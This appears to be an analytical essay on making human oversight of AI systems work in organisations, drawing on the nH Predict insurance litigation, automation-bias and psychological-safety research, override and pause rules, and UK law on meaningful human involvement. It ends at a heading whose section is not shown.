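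UnitedHealth denied that naviHealth uses the tool to refuse care or gives employees incentives to do so. A spokesperson said the 1 per cent target was one of several performance measures, that supervisors looked into the reasons when someone missed it, and that nobody applied it to an individual patient's care.

Patients and their families sued the same month. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company disciplines and dismisses employees who deviate from the software's predictions. The complaint cites STAT's reporting for this, so it adds little independent evidence. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two surviving contract claims depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

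UnitedHealth Group gives its fullest answer in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The company says that coordinators may approve care but only physicians may refuse it. Physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict, which coordinators use to plan discharges and to help set dates for reviewing a patient's case. The company also offered documents to show that physicians' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied.

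Both accounts could be accurate. The company says coordinators had formal authority to approve more days, which mattered most to patients. The former employees describe a target that made this authority hard to use. Even if physicians were free to decide, they would have depended on coordinators to assemble the medical records and press for a longer stay.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over evaluation, pay and disciplinary records, going back to November 2017, for coordinators and physicians who make these recommendations. These records could show what happened to coordinators who approved longer stays. The magistrate judge disagreed with the company's argument that coordinators' performance measures could not show how physicians reached their decisions. The company must also produce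 documents from its internal AI Review Board about nH Predict. The judge cited a Senate investigation which found that the company's refusal rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth in 2019. It is unclear from that increase alone whether the software, the targets or a stricter reading of Medicare's rules was responsible.

No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denied the allegations about the target and discipline without further explanation. At that point the court had not certified the case as a class action.

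### What to hold overseers accountable for

Overseers should still have to answer for their work. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested the effect of this on students in a simulated flight task. The students tracked a target and watched gauges with the help of an automated aid that sometimes failed. The researchers told some of them that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied which part they would have to justify.

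Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems that the aid had failed to report, and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Accountability for narrower parts of the task, such as response time, did not bring the same benefit.

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), an earlier experiment with 25 professional pilots, found that telling the pilots they were accountable made no clear difference. But those who felt responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Professionals may already assume that they will have to answer for their work, in which case a reminder adds little.

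It also matters whom people expect to answer to. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed a large body of experiments and concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought under fairly narrow conditions. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain it, and the audience should care about accuracy and sound reasoning and not have revealed which answer it prefers. People who know what the audience wants to hear, as a coordinator with a 1 per cent target does, tend to say it.

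For the insurer, this means basing performance reviews on the accuracy of decisions and the quality of checking. Each quarter, a second clinician could decide a sample of a reviewer's claims without seeing the system's recommendation or the reviewer's decision. The sample should include both accepted recommendations and overrides. If managers examine one in ten of each, the reviewer who was 70 per cent sure has a 3 per cent chance of being found wrong after overriding the system and about a 10 per cent chance, through the audit or an appeal, after accepting its recommendation, so the reviewer's interests now match the patient's.

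Managers still need to know how quickly people work, but they should use that figure to plan staffing, not to reward speed. They should not set a target for raising or lowering the override rate. A sample of 20 claims is too small to rank reviewers reliably, because one or two difficult cases can change the result. It is more useful for finding out why two clinicians disagreed. A reviewer who read the record and made a defensible mistake needs different treatment from one who never opened it.

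### Boeing's in-house certifiers

Giving someone an independent job title does not protect them if their employer controls their pay. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers certify parts of their own designs through employees who act on the FAA's behalf. At Boeing, these employees had legal authority to withhold approval, but the company selected, paid and managed them.

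The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure examined this arrangement after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. Its final report, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), cites an internal Boeing survey from November 2016. The certifiers' job required independence, but 39 per cent of those who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions, so it cannot show that pressure caused any particular decision. The committee also found cases in which certifiers knew of safety concerns and did not tell the FAA.

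Boeing later changed who managed the certifiers. In 2024 an expert panel that Congress had required the FAA to convene found that this had reduced the opportunities for interference but still left room for retaliation, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings. A hospital or insurer that appoints an AI safety lead could make the same mistake if the manager whose output the lead can stop also decides the lead's pay rise. A more senior manager with no stake in that output should make those decisions.

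### Do free overrides make decisions worse?

Giving overseers more freedom can lead to worse decisions. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a test to predict which applicants would do well in low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations made worse hires on average. This is a serious objection to giving overseers more authority, because the managers had real authority and apparently used it to act on their own mistakes or biases.

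Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County seem to have used their discretion better than the hiring managers did. A technical fault once caused the county's child-welfare tool to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) found that the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 9 per cent under the workers' decisions, compared with 20 per cent if the algorithm had decided alone. The effect on accuracy was less clear. One likely reason the workers did better than the managers is that they had heard the caller's account, which the algorithm did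 not use.

Whether overrides help depends on how often they are right and how much harm each type of mistake does. Suppose correcting a wrong output prevents harm *b*, and replacing a right one causes harm *c*. Overriding then reduces harm overall when the proportion of overrides that are right is greater than *c* / (*b* + *c*). If the two harms are equal, more than half the overrides must be right. If wrongly refusing a treatment does ten times as much harm as wrongly paying for one, overriding refusals reduces harm as long as more than one in eleven of those overrides is right. Overriding decisions to pay would reduce harm only if more than ten in eleven of those overrides were right.

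The insurer can therefore give reviewers wide freedom to override refusals and much less freedom to issue new ones. If audits show that one type of override usually makes decisions worse, managers can retrain the reviewers or require a second opinion for that type, but they should not punish reviewers for using a power the policy gave them.

### Who may override, pause and reverse

The insurer could write its rules like this:

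| Decision | Who can make it | Who can reverse it | What they write down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a refusal to a payment | The reviewer alone | A second clinician, after speaking to the reviewer | One sentence and the evidence |
| Change a payment to a refusal | The reviewer and a clinician together | An appeals reviewer outside the claims team | The evidence and the coverage rule |
| Pause the system's use in one queue | Any reviewer in that queue | The safety lead on duty | What went wrong and which claims it may affect |
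| Pause the whole system | The safety lead on duty | A senior manager with no output target for claims | The reasons for the pause and for the restart |

Reviewers can make the less harmful change, allowing care, on their own, because waiting for approval would delay treatment and give a supervisor the chance to discourage them. A change that could deny someone care needs a second person's approval. naviHealth's stated rule is similar, in that coordinators may approve care but only physicians may refuse it. This is a sensible approach, although a strict target can undermine even a well-designed rule.

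Reviewers also need the power to pause their own queue, because they are likely to notice first when the system starts repeating a mistake. Stopping the whole system affects many more patients, so it makes sense to give that decision to someone who can see reports from every queue. The threshold for pausing is a separate decision, but everyone on a shift should know who can make it, even overnight.

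Senior managers are responsible for the service and need some way to reverse a mistaken override or pause. But if they can do so quietly, the overseer again has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Whoever reverses a decision should sign the reversal and explain it to the overseer. The overseer may learn from the explanation, and a manager who has to give one may think harder before restarting the system.

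Recording a decision should take roughly the same effort whichever way the overseer decides. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend that people using AI for high-stakes decisions justify each one in their own words. Requiring this for acceptances too would remove some of the advantage of agreeing with the AI. But at 30 seconds per output, a reviewer handling 55 outputs a shift would spend almost half an hour writing justifications, so the insurer might require them only for refusals of expensive or urgent treatment. The article is a perspective piece and did not test whether written justifications improve decisions.

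### The UK test for meaningful human involvement

A high-risk system remains subject to the EU's AI Act even with a human reviewer. In the UK, adding a reviewer can put a decision outside the rules on automated decisions, but only if the reviewer's involvement is meaningful.

*Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the part of the Data Protection Act that applies to law enforcement bodies, defines a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The rule for other organisations uses the same test. Parliament amended the text in 2025, and the amended version has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. If a solely automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must generally tell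 them about it and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

*What is ADM*, by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of an insurer that makes an automated decision by basing a premium on a risk score without meaningful human involvement. Chambers' commentary for employers, *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, says that meaningful involvement requires a person who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change the outcome. The ICO's older guidance on AI also expects reviewers to weigh the recommendation against other information, and warns against token involvement.

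A reviewer who clicks "accept" on every score would fail this test. An investigator would find it harder to judge a reviewer who reads every file and has written authority to change the result, but knows that managers punish people who use it. "Authority" could mean formal authority alone, although it is hard to call someone's involvement meaningful if they dare not disagree. An organisation that wants to rely on its reviewers should therefore keep evidence of how it treats those who override scores, including their performance reviews.

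The ICO published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) as a draft for consultation on 31 March, so the details may still change. It plans to withdraw the previous version once the new one is final. The ICO's accompanying *ADM impact assessment* (2026), from May, notes evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

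## How leaders' conduct affects whether staff speak up

A radiologist who has seen an AI tool miss three bleeds in a month can correct her own reports, but only the clinical safety officer or the head of department can restrict the tool. Whether she tells them depends largely on how she expects them to respond.

### What a worried employee weighs up

In a simple model, her decision depends on four things: *p*, the chance that the software really has got worse; *q*, the chance that the department would act on a correct warning; *b*, the value she places on fixing the problem; and *c*, the personal downside she expects from speaking up. Speaking up is worthwhile for her when *p* × *q* × *b* is greater than *c*.

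Suppose she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the three misses are more than bad luck, and a 50 per cent chance that her head of department would act on a correct warning. That gives a 30 per cent chance that her warning leads to a fix, so she will speak up if the personal harm she expects from doing so is less than 30 per cent of the value she places on a fix. If the head did nothing about her last two warnings, she might lower the second estimate to 10 per cent, which reduces the limit to 6 per cent. That discourages her as much as a fivefold increase in the expected harm would.

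Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, describes people's beliefs about what happens to those who speak up as mostly tacit and taken for granted. These beliefs can differ a lot within one organisation. In an earlier hospital study, a nurse in one team told her that nobody feared reporting a drug error to the nurse manager, because the drugs were so toxic. A nurse in another team at the same hospital said that people who made mistakes got "put on trial". Edmondson also distinguishes the embarrassment of looking incompetent from the more tangible harm that can follow when the people who hear an objection also decide on promotions, raises and assignments.

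A leader who asks for objections makes speaking up seem less risky, because the employee is then doing what the boss requested. The invitation may also make her more confident that she is right. *Making it safe* (Nembhard and Edmondson, 2006) cites earlier research in which low-status people tended to underestimate their own contribution and hold back valid information.

A leader who admits a mistake mainly reduces the penalty staff expect for being wrong. This matters a good deal with AI, because someone who watches a system that is nearly always right will raise many unfounded suspicions. A sharp reply to a concern increases the expected penalty for everyone who hears it, including people who have never tried to object. Not responding lowers *q*, and managers probably notice this effect least, because an unanswered message causes no visible conflict.

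The same person can be afraid to speak up and also believe it would be futile. Ward, Ní Shé and colleagues (2019), in *The co-design, implementation and evaluation of a serious board game*, asked junior doctors at two Irish hospitals about reporting safety incidents. One said, "we cannot really critique people above us as a rule", and also described a strong feeling that incident forms "just end up in a shredder". A friendlier consultant might have eased the doctor's fear of criticising seniors, but the belief that reporting was futile would have remained until somebody read the forms and replied.

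### What surveys of teams have found

Edmondson studied 51 work teams in a manufacturing company. She expected people to reveal errors when they believed the team would not reject them for it and could make good use of the information. Teams with more psychological safety did more of what she calls learning behaviour, such as asking for help, seeking feedback and talking about errors. Teams that did more of this also performed better. After she controlled for psychological safety, a team's belief in its own ability was not linked to learning behaviour.

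That result may not mean that fear matters more than futility, because a team can be confident in itself without expecting management to act. The radiologist may think highly of her colleagues and still doubt that the hospital would switch off software it has just bought.

Nembhard and Edmondson surveyed physicians, nurses and respiratory therapists in 23 neonatal intensive care units that were trying to improve their care. People in higher-status professions felt safer speaking up. Staff also felt safer in units with more inclusive leaders, meaning those who invited and appreciated other people's contributions through their words and deeds, and status made less difference in those units. This is relevant to AI because overseers often rank well below the people who chose the system, as naviHealth's care coordinators presumably did.

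A later survey suggests that encouraging staff to speak up may not bring out all the concerns they are withholding. Lee and Dahinten (2021) surveyed 526 nurses at three South Korean hospitals. Nurses who rated their manager as more inclusive reported speaking up more (a correlation of 0.50) and withholding concerns less, but the second correlation was much weaker (-0.21). Speaking up and withholding concerns were only loosely related (-0.28), so a manager who hears plenty of suggestions could still be missing a serious concern.

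Recent research has found a similar pattern. *Antecedents of Workplace Psychological Safety in Public Safety and Frontline Healthcare* (Ip, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 studies published since 2010 and found that psychological safety tended to be higher with inclusive leaders, less rigid hierarchies and open communication. Eleven of the studies surveyed people only once, three followed them over time and two were field experiments. The review concluded that the studies could not support firm claims about causes or effect sizes.

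A one-time survey cannot show which way the influence runs. Inclusive leaders may make staff feel safe, but staff who already feel safe may also rate their manager more kindly. A manager whose team speaks frankly and performs well has less reason to snap at anyone. Good staffing could improve both the manager's temper and the team's willingness to talk. And when a nurse rates both her manager and herself, her mood can affect both answers.

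### A surgeon's manner in a simulated operation

An experiment can establish the direction of causation by controlling how the leader behaves. *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014) did this with 55 medical students. The researchers trained the students on a surgical simulator to burn tissue before cutting it, then had each of them assist a senior surgeon in a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube.

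The surgeon followed an encouraging script with 28 randomly chosen students, with lines such as "Your opinion is important." The other 27 heard a discouraging script, with lines such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." The operation was otherwise identical. At one point the surgeon told each student to cut without burning first. The researchers counted students as speaking up only if they questioned the instruction and did not cut.

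23 of 28 students (82 per cent) spoke up with the encouraging surgeon, compared with 8 of 27 (30 per cent) with the discouraging one. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the two groups did not differ significantly in personality, training level or sex.

This is strong evidence that a leader's manner can affect whether people object, at least for the next hour. But the participants were students in a single simulated session, with no patient at risk. The experiment doesn't show whether one friendly briefing would still have an effect after months of working with the same surgeon, or whether it would outweigh a reputation for shouting. It also had no group with a neutral surgeon, so the encouraging script may have made students more likely to object, the discouraging one may have made them less likely to, or both.

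The conditions also made objecting easier than it usually is for someone overseeing AI. The students had just learned the correct order, so they could be almost certain that the instruction was wrong. They were holding the instrument, so they could prevent the mistake at once by refusing to cut. In terms of the model, *p* and *q* were high and the scripts mostly changed *c*. The radiologist with three missed bleeds is less sure of her case and needs other people to act, so a leader's pleasant manner alone may help her less. Even under the best conditions, 5 of the 28 students did not meet the researchers' standard for speaking up.

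### Training people to speak up

Many organisations try to train staff to object. Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2015) tested such training in *Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room*. Anaesthesiologists attended a workshop, then took part in simulated operations that gave them reasons to challenge a colleague. The workshop did not make them more likely to speak up. Only a quarter of participants challenged a fellow anaesthesiologist, according to *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions to improve psychological safety* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020).

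Other attempts to get staff to speak up did better, though O'Donovan and McAuliffe's review of 14 healthcare programmes found mixed results. An earlier workshop by Pian-Smith and colleagues, similar to Raemer's, improved speaking up among anaesthesiologists, but the organisers had told participants to expect chances to practise it. In another study, trained teams shared more information and were more assertive than untrained teams in a simulated resuscitation.

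Programmes that involved leaders had mixed results too. One showed nurses videos in which senior staff said they expected and supported objections, then had the nurses discuss what stopped them from speaking up and write action plans. Their scores on a speaking-up survey improved, while those of a comparison group did not. Another showed trainee doctors videos of senior physicians talking about their own difficulties as interns. The trainees' attitudes to challenging seniors improved, but their behaviour in test exercises did not. The reviewers noted that few of the 14 programmes had objective measures of success, so some of the improvements may be only in self-reports.

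Ward and colleagues tried to reach both junior doctors and consultants (senior doctors) at two Irish teaching hospitals. The junior doctors played a board game in which they discussed real safety incidents, and the researchers planned workshops to make consultants more responsive to junior doctors' concerns. At one hospital, only 8 of 240 consultants attended. At the other, the workshop took place after the researchers had finished collecting their follow-up surveys. The study therefore can't show whether the workshops would have worked, but the low attendance suggests how hard it can be to get busy senior staff to take part.

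Reporting by junior doctors still rose in the hospital with the empty workshop. Before the game, those who had seen an incident in the previous week said they had formally reported it in 9 of 41 cases, compared with 14 of 29 afterwards. In the other hospital the figures were 13 of 47 before and 7 of 18 after, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both results are uncertain because staff turnover and voluntary attendance meant that some doctors who answered the later questionnaires had not played the game.

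The junior doctors stayed silent for reasons besides fear. In the hospital where reporting rose, they had rated psychological safety at about 5.5 out of 7 before the game, yet the interns among them had formally reported none of the 25 incidents they had seen. Many thought filing incident forms was the nurses' job. Nurses and care assistants filed 85 per cent of that hospital's reports in 2015, and doctors filed less than 4 per cent. One intern said no senior doctor had ever mentioned filing a report. Consultants could have changed this by filing reports themselves and telling junior doctors they had.

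Reporting increased after the game, but the responses did not improve. Before the game, six of the nine more experienced junior doctors who reported an incident there said they got a satisfactory response. Afterwards, four out of ten did. These numbers are tiny, but if the pattern is real, it could reverse the increase in reporting, because people who report a problem and hear nothing useful have less reason to report again.

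### Trying to change managers at a drug company

The surgical trial controlled what a surgeon said, but an employer has to persuade managers to change, and they may not. *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) tested this in a randomised trial with about 1,000 teams and more than 7,000 employees at the drug company Sandoz/Novartis in autumn 2021.

The company emailed two groups of managers, asking them to hold weekly one-to-one meetings with each team member for six weeks. Managers in the "needs" group received a one-page guide to asking people what mattered to them as individuals, such as career hopes or work-life balance. Those in the "tasks" group received a guide to finding out what was getting in the way of people's work. A third group heard only that the company was studying meeting habits. Managers were free to ignore the emails, but calendar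 records from some teams suggest that one-to-one meetings in the needs group rose by roughly a quarter.

Before and after the trial, employees rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that their team valued different perspectives and that they felt safe sharing feedback with colleagues. The needs group's average rose by 1.82 points more than the control group's, or 2.2 per cent of the starting level of about 83. The tasks group gained less than half as much, and that gain could have been due to chance. The needs guide had a larger effect, 4.4 points, among the third of teams with the lowest starting scores. The tasks guide helped only teams in the middle third, where it added 3 points.

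Staff also answered a separate question about whether they felt free to speak their mind across the company without fear of negative consequences. Neither guide produced a clear improvement. This is probably the more important result for AI oversight, because staff often have to raise concerns about an AI system outside their own team. The radiologist may trust her supervisor and still not dare to tell the hospital's executives that the software they bought is missing bleeds.

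The trial has other limits. The main analysis covered only about 508 teams, because many others had too few survey responses before or after the intervention. The follow-up surveys took place soon after the six weeks, so the effect may have faded later, and they recorded how people felt but not whether anyone objected to anything. But the intervention consisted of a few emails, so even a small gain took little effort.

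Castro and colleagues' 2025 revision of the paper describes data from more than 500 teams and 4,300 employees, and adds that teams in which people feel safe voicing ideas tend to be more innovative, more stable and better at their work. It reports the same basic pattern for the two guides, with particularly strong effects for junior leaders and mostly male teams. It also reports that the meetings led members to see their teams as more innovative, whereas the 2022 version found an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

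None of these trials directly compared changing leaders' behaviour with training their subordinates, so they don't show which matters more. The surgical trial found a large effect from a leader's behaviour, but the surgeon was following a script, and when a real company asked its managers to change, the effect was small. Raemer's trial found no effect from a training workshop, but training seems to have worked in some other cases, including perhaps one of the Irish hospitals, where the leaders barely took part.

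The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that leaders can easily make people stop objecting and that a workshop for subordinates doesn't change what happens to them when they go back to work. Before an organisation trains overseers to object, it should find out how their managers respond to objections. Otherwise it may be teaching people to take a risk that isn't worth taking. Where managers respond badly, the Sandoz results suggest starting with the teams that feel least safe.

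### Can people feel too safe?

Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023), in *The limits of psychological safety*, argue that managers can encourage too much psychological safety. In five studies, covering nursing and four other kinds of work, they found that performance on routine tasks improved with psychological safety only up to a point and could decline at very high levels. The decline was smaller where teams felt collectively accountable for their work. In Knowledge at Wharton's *The downside of psychological safety in the workplace*, Cappelli gives the example of a nurse administering medicine, who should follow the standard protocol every time rather than try something different.

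Psych Safety, a practitioner website devoted to the subject, disputes almost every step of the paper's argument. It objects that nursing is complex rather than routine work and that the studies measured performance narrowly. It also argues that the declines were very small, rested on little data at the top of the scale and conflicted with the paper's own statistical models. The website has an interest in defending psychological safety, but its objection about sparse data is serious, because a claim about very high levels of psychological safety depends on having enough teams at those levels.

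Edmondson had already written in 1999 that asking questions and discussing errors takes time, and might reduce efficiency in highly repetitive work that has little need of improvement. She also warned that psychological safety does not mean careless permissiveness.

An insurer's procedure for checking AI outputs will need to improve as the system, the claims and the coverage rules change, even though the work can look repetitive. The insurer still would not want each claims reviewer to invent a new way of checking, or to skip the medical record because nobody will mind. It can require reviewers to open the record every time and also welcome it when one of them points out that the record check is missing errors. Collective accountability would fit this approach well, provided that the team answers for the accuracy of its decisions.

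### When leaders want staff to use more AI

Many leaders now have a stake in AI, which is rarely true of ordinary mistakes. If a chief executive has told everyone to use a tool, an employee who reports its errors may appear to be criticising that decision or resisting change. She may also doubt that anyone wants to know. Both would make her more likely to stay silent, although the available research on AI at work mostly tests this indirectly.

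The best evidence on a strict mandate to use AI comes from a large medical-device company in China. For *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) obtained the full text of every query that about 5,000 employees sent to the company's internal AI assistant. In the assistant's first month, March 2025, only 14.8 per cent of employees tried it. The company then required everyone to send at least 200 queries a month. Those who repeatedly fell short faced a fine of 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay.

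Many more people started using the assistant, but they also gamed the target. Of the employees who used it, 12 per cent sent exactly 200 queries and 95 per cent sent no more than 220. Use surged towards the end of each month. Gong and colleagues classified 31 per cent of the queries as repeated, personal or unrelated to work.

Employees complained that the mandated 200 queries were difficult and time-consuming. Branches passed this on to headquarters, which halved the target after three months. It did so without looking at what people were typing into the assistant, and announced the change in a memo that some branches treated only as guidance. Nineteen branches switched at once, but 15 were still enforcing the old target in December. Where the target fell, employees sent about 30 per cent fewer queries, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90 per cent of the drop. Monthly sales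 among sales staff rose by 7 per cent.

The threat of fines did not stop people from criticising the mandate, but Gong and colleagues did not measure whether it stopped them from reporting wrong answers. The mandate made it easy for anyone with doubts about the assistant to comply without voicing them, and a manager who took high usage as a sign of approval would have been badly misled. Complaints about workload are also safer than complaints about quality, because they don't imply that the company bought or built a poor tool.

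Softer pressure can also affect staff. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026) reports interviews with 21 people at a large Danish software company, a year after it began promoting AI. The company had appointed "AI ambassadors" and given staff an "AI maturity model" for assessing how they used the tools. Interviewees described anxiety about answering for work that AI had produced, and extra effort to understand that work well enough to answer for it. Pressure to adopt AI and unclear rules about its use made this worse. Some found ways to regain control, such as deliberate checking, while others resigned themselves to the situation.

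Few of these people opposed AI itself, so a leader who treats their worries as resistance would misread them and might discourage the people who check the output most carefully. Alami and colleagues recommend that companies stop measuring individuals on adoption and recognise checking as real work. Interviews at one company can't show how common these problems are, but the first recommendation also fits the Chinese results.

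Pressure can also lead people to use AI too little. In the field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI recommendations when an evaluator could see how much they used them, and they performed worse as a result. They feared that using AI would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement. This fear had some basis, because workers who evaluated others penalised three additional uses of AI slightly more than one wrong answer. In both settings people adjusted their use of AI to suit whoever was watching, and an overseer who does this is no longer deciding whether the output is right.

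Psychological safety may help a company introduce AI. *Safety First* (2026) reports a survey of 2,257 employees at a global consulting firm, in which people who felt safer were more likely to have adopted AI tools. Among adopters, feeling safe did not predict how often or how long they used the tools. Leaders who want their staff to try AI therefore have a reason to welcome questions and mistakes, though the survey did not cover whether the same employees would also criticise the tools.

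Staff ratings may not reveal doubts. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (2026) describes a study at another global consulting firm, where employees filled in a short survey and then discussed the same topics with an AI interviewer. In 20 to 41 per cent of the 44 sessions, depending on what counted as a favourable score, someone gave a good rating and later voiced a substantial concern about the same topic. Even in the interviews, people softened their criticism and limited how much they said. The study was about working life in general, but staff asked to rate their leader's favourite AI project could easily give similarly flattering scores.

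Some employers now include AI in performance reviews. *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity company Mimecast grades its employees on AI but gives them no credit for the time it saves. Rewarding saved time would penalise overseers who stop to check. Grading employees on AI may also encourage them to overstate their abilities. *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026) describes research in which some workers exaggerated their AI skills because they feared losing their jobs. Someone who has claimed to be an expert will find it harder to ask whether a strange output is a fault in the system or their own mistake.

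A deployer can reduce these pressures by exempting overseers from any target for AI use and crediting them for errors they find and document. The leader who sponsored the system should personally ask for criticism of it, since staff are most likely to doubt that this leader wants to hear it. At the insurer, that leader could ask each reviewer every week which recommendation they trusted least, and begin the next meeting by saying what the company had done about the previous week's answers. A specific question is harder to deflect with "everything is fine", and hearing what the company did gives reviewers some evidence of whether speaking up changes anything.

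## Making it acceptable to pause an AI deployment

The insurer's rules allow any claims reviewer to pause the AI system in their own queue, but reviewers still have to decide how worried they need to be before doing so. A small suspicion is often enough to justify a pause from the insurer's point of view, but may not be from the reviewer's.

### When a pause is worth its cost

Let *C* be the harm that a pause would do, including delayed claims and extra work for staff. Let *H* be the harm that a fault would do if the system kept running, and *p* the chance that such a fault exists. A pause does harm *C* whether or not there is a fault, while keeping the system running does *p* × *H* of harm on average. If pausing would prevent the harm from a fault, it is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C* / *H*.

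Suppose a pause costs $20,000 and the fault would do $2 million of harm. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 1 per cent. A reviewer who puts the chance at 5 per cent should therefore pause, even though the system is probably fine. A hundred such pauses would cost $2 million and prevent about $10 million of harm, but about 95 of them would be false stops, where nobody finds a fault. If the chance of a fault were just above 1 per cent, about 99 of the hundred would be false stops.

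When most pauses uncover no fault, a manager who judges each one by its result will see them as mistakes and may conclude that staff are too nervous. A record in which nearly every pause uncovers a fault is not necessarily better. It could mean that faults are easy to recognise, or that staff wait until they are almost certain before pausing.

Nobody knows *C* and *H* exactly, but the conclusion holds even if the estimates are far off. If the harm were only a quarter as large, the threshold would be 4 per cent. If a pause would prevent only half the harm, the original threshold would double to 2 per cent. Both are far below the probability at which most people would say they had good reason to think something was wrong.

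### Why an employee waits longer

The reviewer bears neither *C* nor *H*. Suppose the reviewer loses *k* from a false stop, perhaps through embarrassment or a worse appraisal, and *b* from failing to stop a real harm, through blame or guilt. Pausing is better for the reviewer when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *k*, that is, when *p* is greater than *k* / (*k* + *b*).

If *k* and *b* are equal, the reviewer pauses the deployment only when a fault is more likely than not. At a 30 per cent chance of a fault, the insurer expects to lose $600,000 by carrying on and $20,000 by pausing, but the reviewer still has a personal reason to carry on.

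Leaders change this threshold by how they react to false stops. The pairings below are illustrative.

| Reaction to a false stop | Size of *k* | Reviewer pauses when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reprimand | Four times *b* | 80% |
| Lower score in the annual appraisal | Equal to *b* | 50% |
| Sarcastic remark in a meeting | One quarter of *b* | 20% |
| Thanks, but the reviewer has to clear the backlog | One ninth of *b* | 10% |
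| Thanks, and extra staff clear the backlog | One ninety-ninth of *b* | 1% |

Even a mild penalty leaves the reviewer's threshold well above the insurer's. The threshold is higher still if nobody traces most harms back to the person who let them pass. When *k* equals *b*, the threshold is 50 per cent, but if the reviewer expects blame for only one harm in ten, *k* is ten times the expected blame and the threshold rises to 91 per cent. If the manager resents every pause, including the correct ones, the threshold becomes *k* / *b*, and a reviewer for whom the two are equal would never gain by pausing.

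Managers could try to raise *b* by punishing people who miss a fault. Reaching the insurer's 1 per cent threshold this way would require a punishment 99 times as bad as the penalty for a false stop, which would give staff a strong reason to hide faults they had missed. Reducing *k* is safer, but a bonus for every pause would go too far, because staff would gain from pausing without any real suspicion. Managers can avoid both problems by asking whether the reviewer's evidence made a 1 per cent chance of a fault believable, whatever the investigation later finds.

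### What happened when other industries encouraged stopping

Toyota gave its assembly workers a cord to pull when they saw a problem. Pulling it calls a team leader, and the line stops only if the two of them cannot fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station. Most requests for help therefore cause little disruption. The worker also gets an immediate response, so asking for help does not feel futile.

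The cord can work with people who previously had no power to stop the line. In 1984 Toyota and General Motors opened a joint plant, NUMMI, in a closed General Motors factory in California where managers had been determined to keep the line moving. The management scholar Paul Adler reported in *Harvard Business Review* in 1993 that about 85 per cent of the first workforce came from the old factory, and that within about two years NUMMI was more productive than any other General Motors plant. Toyota had also changed job security, hiring and the design of the work, so the cord explains only part of the improvement. But because most of the workers were the same, it is hard to attribute the old plant's habits to their character.

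Airlines have gone further in removing blame, with poorer results. Many promise not to penalise pilots for a go-around, which means abandoning a landing and climbing away to try again. Airlines also agree the trigger in advance. If the aircraft does not have the right speed, path and settings by a fixed height, often 1,000 feet, the approach is unstable and the crew should go around. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation's final report on its go-around project (2017) estimated that 3.5 to 4 per cent of approaches are unstable and that crews abandon only about 3 per cent of those.

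A promise not to blame people reduces *k* but does not change what they believe about *p*. Most unstable approaches end in an ordinary landing, so a pilot who ignores the rule usually learns that following it was unnecessary. The foundation found that pilots often thought the criteria unrealistic and that managers did little when crews disregarded them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a similar process at NASA before the Challenger disaster the "normalization of deviance". *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) quotes her phrase in its review of what past disasters can teach AI developers. An overseer who has ignored the same warning twenty times without harm is in much the same position as these pilots.

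### Deepwater Horizon

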